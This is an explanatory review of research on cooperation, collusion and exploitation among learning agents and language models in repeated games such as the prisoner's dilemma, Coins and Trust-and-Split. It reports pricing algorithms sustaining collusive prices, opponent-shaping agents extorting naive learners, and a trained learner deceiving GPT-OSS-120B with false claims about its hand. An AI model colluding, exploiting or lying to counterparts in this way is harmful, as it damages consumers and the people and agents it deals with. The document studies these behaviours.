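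Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, asked whether firms would choose cooperative software if they knew it would face rivals it had not trained with. They trained 1,000 Q-learning policies in pairs and sorted them by how well each cooperated with its training partner and how well it did against a rival that knew the policy and played the best reply. They then combined these policies with fast or slow learning rates and had each play against policies other than its training partner for 10,000 rounds, about three months if prices change every 15 minutes.

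Partners that had trained together could score above 80% on the same sort of index. Each of the ten strategies averaged between 28% and 41% when it faced all ten equally often. But firms that choose their software carefully can do better. In one equilibrium, where neither firm would gain by switching software, both chose policies that were easy to exploit but learned fast, and they reached about 70%. In another, they mixed these with policies that were hard to exploit and reached about 50%.

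The learning rate mattered because an easily exploited policy does better if it can change quickly, while one that is already hard to exploit tends to do better if it changes slowly. With only 3,000 rounds, firms had less time to correct a bad start, which favoured policies that were safe from the outset.

Cooperation also required sellers to have similar costs. When one seller had lower costs, its best choice was a competitive policy, and high prices no longer lasted. In earlier simulations by Calvano and colleagues, sellers with even more unequal costs had sustained high prices, but both had used the same algorithm with the same settings.

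### Rivals trained to exploit

An unfamiliar partner may also have trained specifically to exploit others. Fixed tit-for-tat copes well with such a partner because it never falls more than one defection behind. A learner that only starts near tit-for-tat is less safe. Lu and colleagues built one called M-MAML, which begins every series with a trained policy and then improves it as a naive learner would. On a scale where mutual cooperation scores 2 and mutual defection scores 1, M-MAML averaged 1.75 against a naive learner. Against M-FOS it averaged only 1.14, while M-FOS averaged 2.33. M-FOS could lead it away from the starting policy that had protected it.

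To look for weaknesses in DUOS, Lee and colleagues trained a new opponent that saw DUOS's current policy before every match. Against DUOS, this opponent earned about 0.08 points a round more than tit-for-tat did, a surprisingly small gain given what it could see. A better-trained opponent might gain more.

POLA did less well in a test of this kind. In Coins, Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues used a search program to find good replies to several agents. Against POLA, the program earned more by sometimes defecting than it would have by always cooperating. Against BRS, it found nothing better than full cooperation. The tradeoff was that BRS retaliated less strongly against a player that always took every coin.

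### Is extortion a step towards cooperation or a harm?

Researchers disagree about how to judge algorithms that exploit naive learners. Meulemans and colleagues support the favourable view that extortion leaves the naive learner better off than mutual defection would and is a step towards full cooperation between more capable agents.

Some strategies seem to combine extortion and cooperation. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019) reports that sophisticated strategies extorted weaker ones but cooperated with others like themselves. Several of these strategies had emerged from training for high payoffs, without instruction to extort. DUOS fits the same description.

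The tournament gives the favourable view some support. Mutual defection yields 1 point a round, and the naive learner averaged more than that against seven of its eight rivals, including 2.60 against LOLA-OM.

The exception is DUOS, which left the naive learner with 0.90 points a round. Strict extortion cannot push a player below 1 point, because the player can always secure that much by defecting. DUOS, and M-FOS in its original experiments, took more than an extortioner can by staying ahead of a rival that adjusted too slowly. The naive learner ended up worse off than if it had never tried to cooperate.

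Opponent shaping looks like a security problem for the learner being shaped. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) uses M-FOS as a case study. M-FOS works without access to its rival's learning rule, so keeping that rule secret would not protect a simple learner.

Much depends on whether learning to exploit others leads to cooperation. M-FOS and SHAPER both learned to exploit naive learners, but they mostly defected when they met in the prisoner's dilemma. Meulemans and colleagues expect two extortioners to become cooperative only if they keep training against each other, and the networks in the tournament stayed fixed, so this result does not refute them. But if a designer trains agents only on naive learners and then releases them, the agents will have learned to exploit without going through the further training that is supposed to make them cooperate.

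An algorithm can also score well without exploiting a partner. LOLA-OM came second in the prisoner's dilemma, though it earned only slightly more than the naive learner when the two played each other. It could do this partly because it had access to its rival's payoffs, unlike DUOS, SHAPER and M-FOS.

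## Does cooperation carry over to larger games and language models?

In the prisoner's dilemma, every move is either cooperation or defection. In a larger game, a player cooperates or defects through a long series of moves, most of which are harmless on their own, so tit-for-tat has no obvious action to copy. The player has to work out what its rival has been doing, how much harm this has caused and what reply would be fitting. The harm may also take a long time to show up in the player's own payoffs, as it did in Fishery.

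Researchers often study this problem with three games in which players move around a grid:

- In Coins, described earlier, taking a coin of the other player's colour earns 1 point but costs that player 2.
- In Cleanup, players get 1 point for every apple they pick. Waste builds up in a river away from the apples, and the more waste there is, the more slowly apples grow. Cleaning the river earns nothing, so each player would rather pick apples while others clean.
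- In Harvest, players also get 1 point per apple. Apples grow back faster when there are other apples nearby, and a patch that players have picked bare never recovers. Each player gains by picking quickly, but if everyone does so, the apples soon run out.

Coins is a game for two, while Cleanup and Harvest usually have more players, who each see only part of the grid.

### High scores in Coins

Lee and colleagues held a separate tournament for Coins on a grid of nine squares. Each pair played 16 episodes of 16 steps, and learners could update their policies between episodes. The naive learner used PPO, a standard policy-gradient method. The table gives average points per step:

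| Entrant | Score | Against the naive learner (own payoff, naive learner's payoff) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | 0.33 | 0.53, −0.75 |
| M-FOS | 0.19 | 0.41, −0.45 |
| DUOS | 0.05 | 0.23, −0.22 |
| Naive learner | −0.29 | – |
| Reciprocator | −0.56 | −0.27, 0.26 |

These scores do not reflect cooperation. Taking a coin of one's own colour raises the pair's combined score by 1 and taking one of the other colour lowers it by 1, so two players who ignored colour would together score about zero. The combined score was below zero in nine of the ten pairings and only 0.01 in the tenth, between DUOS and the naive learner. SHAPER won by taking more from its rivals than they took from it, and its score against a copy of itself was the worst of the five.

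DUOS came third with a rule that had turned into ordinary policy-gradient learning. In Coins, the rule could only multiply each ordinary update by a number between −1 and 1, chosen according to the coins the players had last collected. After training, this number was close to 1 in every situation, so the updates hardly changed. DUOS probably did not learn to shape its rivals in Coins because this rule was more limited than the one in the prisoner's dilemma, where it could choose the change in each probability directly.

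Reciprocator's last place is weak evidence against it because the tournament stopped after 16 episodes, and in its designers' experiments its effect on a rival appeared only after about 25. Advantage Alignment did not take part because it had failed Lee and colleagues' checks in the prisoner's dilemma.

Training partners mattered here too. Two M-FOS agents that had trained partly with each other averaged about 0.07 points each per step, and so did two copies of a DUOS variant trained only in self-play. These gains are modest, but they show that the players took their own coins more often than each other's.

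### Retaliation in a group

With more than two players, retaliation also hurts players who cooperated. Suppose five players each play the prisoner's dilemma with the other four, and each has to choose one action for all four games. If everyone cooperates, each gets 12 points. A lone defector gets 20, and the others get 9 each. If one of the others retaliates by defecting, the original defector still gets 16, more than it would have got by cooperating, while the three remaining cooperators drop to 6 each. The original defector gets less than 12 only if at least three players retaliate.

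Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, made nearly the whole group retaliate. Their groups in Cleanup and Harvest had one selfish learner, which they called the innovator, and four imitators that learned to be as helpful or harmful as the innovator. An imitator works as follows:

1. It estimates how much each of the innovator's actions raises or lowers its own future reward, compared with what it would otherwise expect. This is the action's "niceness".
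2. It keeps a running total of the innovator's niceness, in which older actions gradually count for less.
3. It uses the same estimates to keep a total for its own actions.
4. It subtracts a penalty from its reward, in proportion to the square of the difference between the two totals.

For example, suppose that taking the other player's coin has a niceness of −1 and that the total fades by 10% per step. If the innovator takes one such coin and the imitator takes none, the squared difference is 1 at first and 0.12 ten steps later. The imitator can remove the penalty by taking a coin in return, but if it waits too long, it has little reason to retaliate. The penalty also applies if the imitator is nicer than the innovator, which stops it from cooperating unconditionally.

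The imitator must see the innovator's situation and actions, but the only rewards it needs to see are its own. It also doesn't need to know in advance which actions are cooperative. However, it judges its own actions by what it has learned from the innovator's, so the method works only if both have the same possible actions and the same payoffs. Eccles and colleagues also tested imitators with a ready-made measure of niceness, such as the number of times a player had cleaned the river.

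In Cleanup, groups with either kind of imitator did much better than a group of selfish learners. In a typical episode, the innovator occasionally went to clean the river, and several imitators joined it. In Harvest, the average time at which selfish learners picked an apple was only a tenth of the way through the episode, whereas steady picking would have put it at the halfway point. Groups with imitators also overharvested at first, but later learned to pick more slowly and collected more apples.

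Eccles and colleagues then grouped several copies of a trained innovator without any imitators and let them keep learning. The copies soon cleaned less and became more selfish, so the innovator had cooperated only while the others gave it an incentive to.

The imitators did worse in Coins than amTFT, Lerer and Peysakhovich's algorithm for switching between a cooperative and a selfish policy. Eccles and colleagues think amTFT's abrupt switches make it clearer to a learning rival that defection has consequences. But amTFT needs an accurate model of the game and a single agreed way to cooperate. In Cleanup, some players have to clean while others pick, so there are many equally good ways to divide the work.

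In these experiments, four of the five players had a built-in reward for reciprocating, and all four followed the same leader. We cannot tell from these results what one reciprocating player should do about one defector in an otherwise cooperative group. In Cleanup and Harvest, players can fine one another, which at least hurts only the intended target. Lee and colleagues tested Reciprocator, a newer algorithm with a similar built-in reward, with only two players. They left Harvest and Cleanup for future work.

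### Leaving a defector

A player who can change partners can punish a defector without harming anyone else. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Defection at First Sight*, gave this option to 20 Q-learners that played the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. After each round, either player could end the partnership, and players without a partner got a new one at random. The learners saw their current partner's last action and whether they had played together before, but knew nothing about a new partner's past. Each episode lasted 20 rounds, but the learners did not see the round number, so they could not learn to defect only at the end.

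When the researchers matched players at random in every round, the learners soon defected. When players could instead choose whether to leave their partners, about 75% of games ended in mutual cooperation, although this took around 5 million episodes, or 100 million rounds. Most learners defected in the first round with a new partner but stayed with that partner. From the second round on, they usually cooperated or played tit-for-tat, and many left a partner that defected.

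The opening defection lowers the payoff from changing partners, but one round of it isn't enough to deter an exploiter. A player who defects in the first round, exploits the new partner in the second and then moves on gets 1 point and then 5, which adds up to 60 points over 20 rounds. A player who stays and cooperates from the second round gets 58. The exploiter's main obstacle is finding new partners to exploit, because cooperators tend to stay together and the players looking for a partner are increasingly other defectors.

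When Russell and colleagues let the learners use a separate policy in the second round as well, mutual cooperation fell to about 60%. Most learners defected for two rounds before cooperating. This makes exploitation less attractive, because payoffs of 1, 1 and 5 average only 2.33, but it also wastes more of the episode. The researchers suggest that having more policies to choose from made it harder for learners to learn which ones led to stable partnerships.

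In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, Leung, Turrini and colleagues let 30 Q-learners choose which of the others to play. The payoffs were the same except that a lone defector got 4 points. Each learner remembered the last action it had seen each of the others take. When learners saw only their own games, the rate of mutual cooperation was below 20%. The rate rose above 40% when both partners, not only the one who chose, updated how they chose partners. It rose above 90% when one randomly chosen outsider also watched each game.

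The two studies seem to disagree about whether direct experience is enough. One likely reason is that players in Leung and colleagues' game could not refuse a partner who had chosen them. A defector could keep choosing a cooperator that had already learned to avoid it, whereas Russell and colleagues' cooperators could leave after a single round. Observers help only if players can recognise one another, which Russell and colleagues' learners did not need to do.

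### Habits that language models bring to a game

A language model has already learned a lot from human writing and its developer's later training before its first match. Its parameters normally stay fixed during play, but it can still read the record of a match and respond, much as Weis and colleagues' sequence models did. If it reciprocates cooperation from the start, it learned to do so in training rather than from its current partner.

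In the early study *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play games of fixed length with each other and with human-like strategies. The models did well in games like the prisoner's dilemma, where looking after one's own interests is rewarded, but less well in games that required coordination.

Felipe Affonso used the same prompt format for 25 newer models in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. Affonso gave each model the payoffs, the number of rounds and both players' past moves, then asked for its next move. Neutral letters replaced the words "cooperate" and "defect". The prisoner's dilemma had payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and lasted ten rounds.

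Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows how often three of the models cooperated after each action by the other player, and in the last round:

| Model | After cooperation | After defection | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | Below 2.7% |

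Claude Opus 4.6 played something close to tit-for-tat and often cooperated even when its partner could no longer retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro also reciprocated but used its knowledge of when the game would end, while GPT-5 Nano almost always defected. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after its partner defected (22.2%) than after its partner cooperated (14.3%), the opposite of tit-for-tat.

The developer was a better predictor of cooperation than the model's size or ability to reason. Cooperation rates also changed between versions. Among OpenAI's smaller models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. A company that updates its negotiation software could therefore find that it cooperates much more or much less often than before.

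These figures are not exactly comparable across models, because the models at the two ends of the range faced different partners. Nine of the strongest models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only against fixed strategies, and only once in each pairing. The other 16, including GPT-5 Nano, also played against each other.

Other experiments suggest that many models' choices depend little on whether they will play the same partner again. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares play with fixed and shuffled partners. People cooperated in 56.1% of rounds with a fixed partner and in 28.5% when partners were shuffled. Among the models, Gemma's rate fell the most, from 93% to 88%. Qwen cooperated in every round in both conditions, and Phi cooperated more with shuffled partners (50%) than with a fixed one (28%). A model can therefore cooperate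 often while hardly responding to the incentives that sustain cooperation between people.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (October 2026) shows a similar pattern in groups of six. It uses a collective-risk dilemma, in which players contribute to a shared target and risk losing what they kept if the group falls short. Groups made up entirely of Claude Haiku 4.5 reached the target every time, whether the risk was 10% or 90%. Groups of GPT-5.6 Luna reached it 75% to 80% of the time, and the level of risk had no clear effect.

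The mix of models mattered much more. This table shows how often groups succeeded when Qwen3-235B filled the remaining places:

| Partner model | One of six players | Three of six | Five of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 77% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0% | 7% | 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3% | 3% | 30% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always succeeded in groups made up only of its copies, but this success did not carry over to groups that included a different model. Adding one player from a successful model did not always help either. Groups of five copies of GPT-5.6 Luna and one of Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 53% of the time, less often than groups of six copies of GPT-5.6 Luna.

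A user's instructions can override a model's default behavior. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), models were instructed to produce aggressive, cooperative or neutral strategies. GPT-5.4 Mini's neutral strategies cooperated with each other 88% of the time, but its aggressive ones did so less than 1% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was harder to make aggressive, and its aggressive strategies still cooperated with each other 41% of the time.

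Even the names of the actions can affect whether a language model cooperates. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Marta Emili Garcia Segura, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi used Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Before any further training, its probability of cooperating in the first round was 68% when the actions were named N and Y, but only 12% when they were named I and X. The payoffs were the same, so the difference came from associations the model had learned before the game.

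### What language models learn from playing

These habits can disappear if a model keeps learning from its own payoffs. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in self-play. They called the actions A and B and did not mention the prisoner's dilemma, which was probably in the models' training data. All the models cooperated somewhat at first, but ordinary reinforcement learning led them to defect, as it does with much smaller learners.

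Garcia Segura and colleagues found the same result when two copies of Gemma 2 2B learned together. They then turned one copy into a shaper, using a method derived from M-FOS and SHAPER. Each training series had five episodes of 20 rounds, and only the other copy, the naive learner, updated its parameters between episodes.

Both players saw the payoffs and what each had done in the previous round. The shaper also saw how many times each of the four outcomes had occurred so far in the series. The prompts did not mention the number of rounds, although the shaper could have added up these counts to work out how many had been played.

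In this game, a player who defected alone got 4 points and the other player got 0. Each got 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. After training, the shaper averaged 3.96 points a round and the naive learner 0.10, so the naive learner cooperated almost all the time with a player that almost always defected. It would have earned at least 1 point a round by always defecting. The results were almost the same in matches of 50 and 100 rounds, but neither player was still learning in those matches, so this does not show that the exploitation would survive further training.

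The shaper's extra information does not fully explain its success, because both players still ended up defecting when a naive learner received similar counts within each episode. But the rival may also have been easy to exploit because it rarely tried the other action. With the actions listed in reverse order, both players began by cooperating about 99% of the time, and some runs stayed that way until the researchers added a reward for exploration.

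The same method produced cooperation when the researchers raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6. The shaper then averaged 5.88 points and the naive learner 2.86, close to full cooperation. The naive learner's payoffs were unchanged, so the shaper led it to cooperate even though the learner could still gain by defecting.

Piche and colleagues instead used Advantage Alignment to train Qwen 2.5 7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters. Each agent trained against its current self and saved earlier versions. Training required the other player's advantages, which come from its payoffs, but the finished agent needed only its own view of the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, copies of the agent playing each other averaged 2.96 points out of a possible 3. Against a player that always defected, the agent cooperated in the first round and then defected. The researchers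 used matches of fixed length and found no difference when the length was random.

They also tested whether the result carried over to a larger game, Trust-and-Split, in which two players divide ten coins. Each round, the player with the winning rock, paper, scissors hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values it at 1. Each player sees only its own hand. The players exchange messages and then each ask for a number of coins. If both ask for all ten, they get five each, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5. If the player who values the coins less leaves all ten to the other, the payoffs are 100 and 0, an average of 50. The roles change at random, so both players gain in the long run by being honest and leaving the coins to whoever values them more.

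Ordinary learners told the truth about their hands but asked for all the coins, and averaged 27.5 points. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment averaged 41.6 when playing copies of themselves. They asked for more when a partner had been greedy and returned to cooperation when the partner did. Untrained models given a simple instruction to reciprocate behaved much like tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, but did not cooperate reliably in the larger games.

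The trained agents also resisted exploitation better than a much larger model that had not trained for the game. Piche and colleagues trained a new selfish learner against GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, at a low reasoning setting. The learner found that it could sometimes persuade the model to ask for fewer coins by claiming that scissors beat rock. When selfish learners trained against fixed Advantage Alignment agents instead, they learned to cooperate because they could not earn more by exploiting those agents.

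Advantage Alignment failed in two of the eight Qwen runs, which ended in greedy play. With the same settings, all three Trust-and-Split runs of another model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down, and the model began to produce malformed text.
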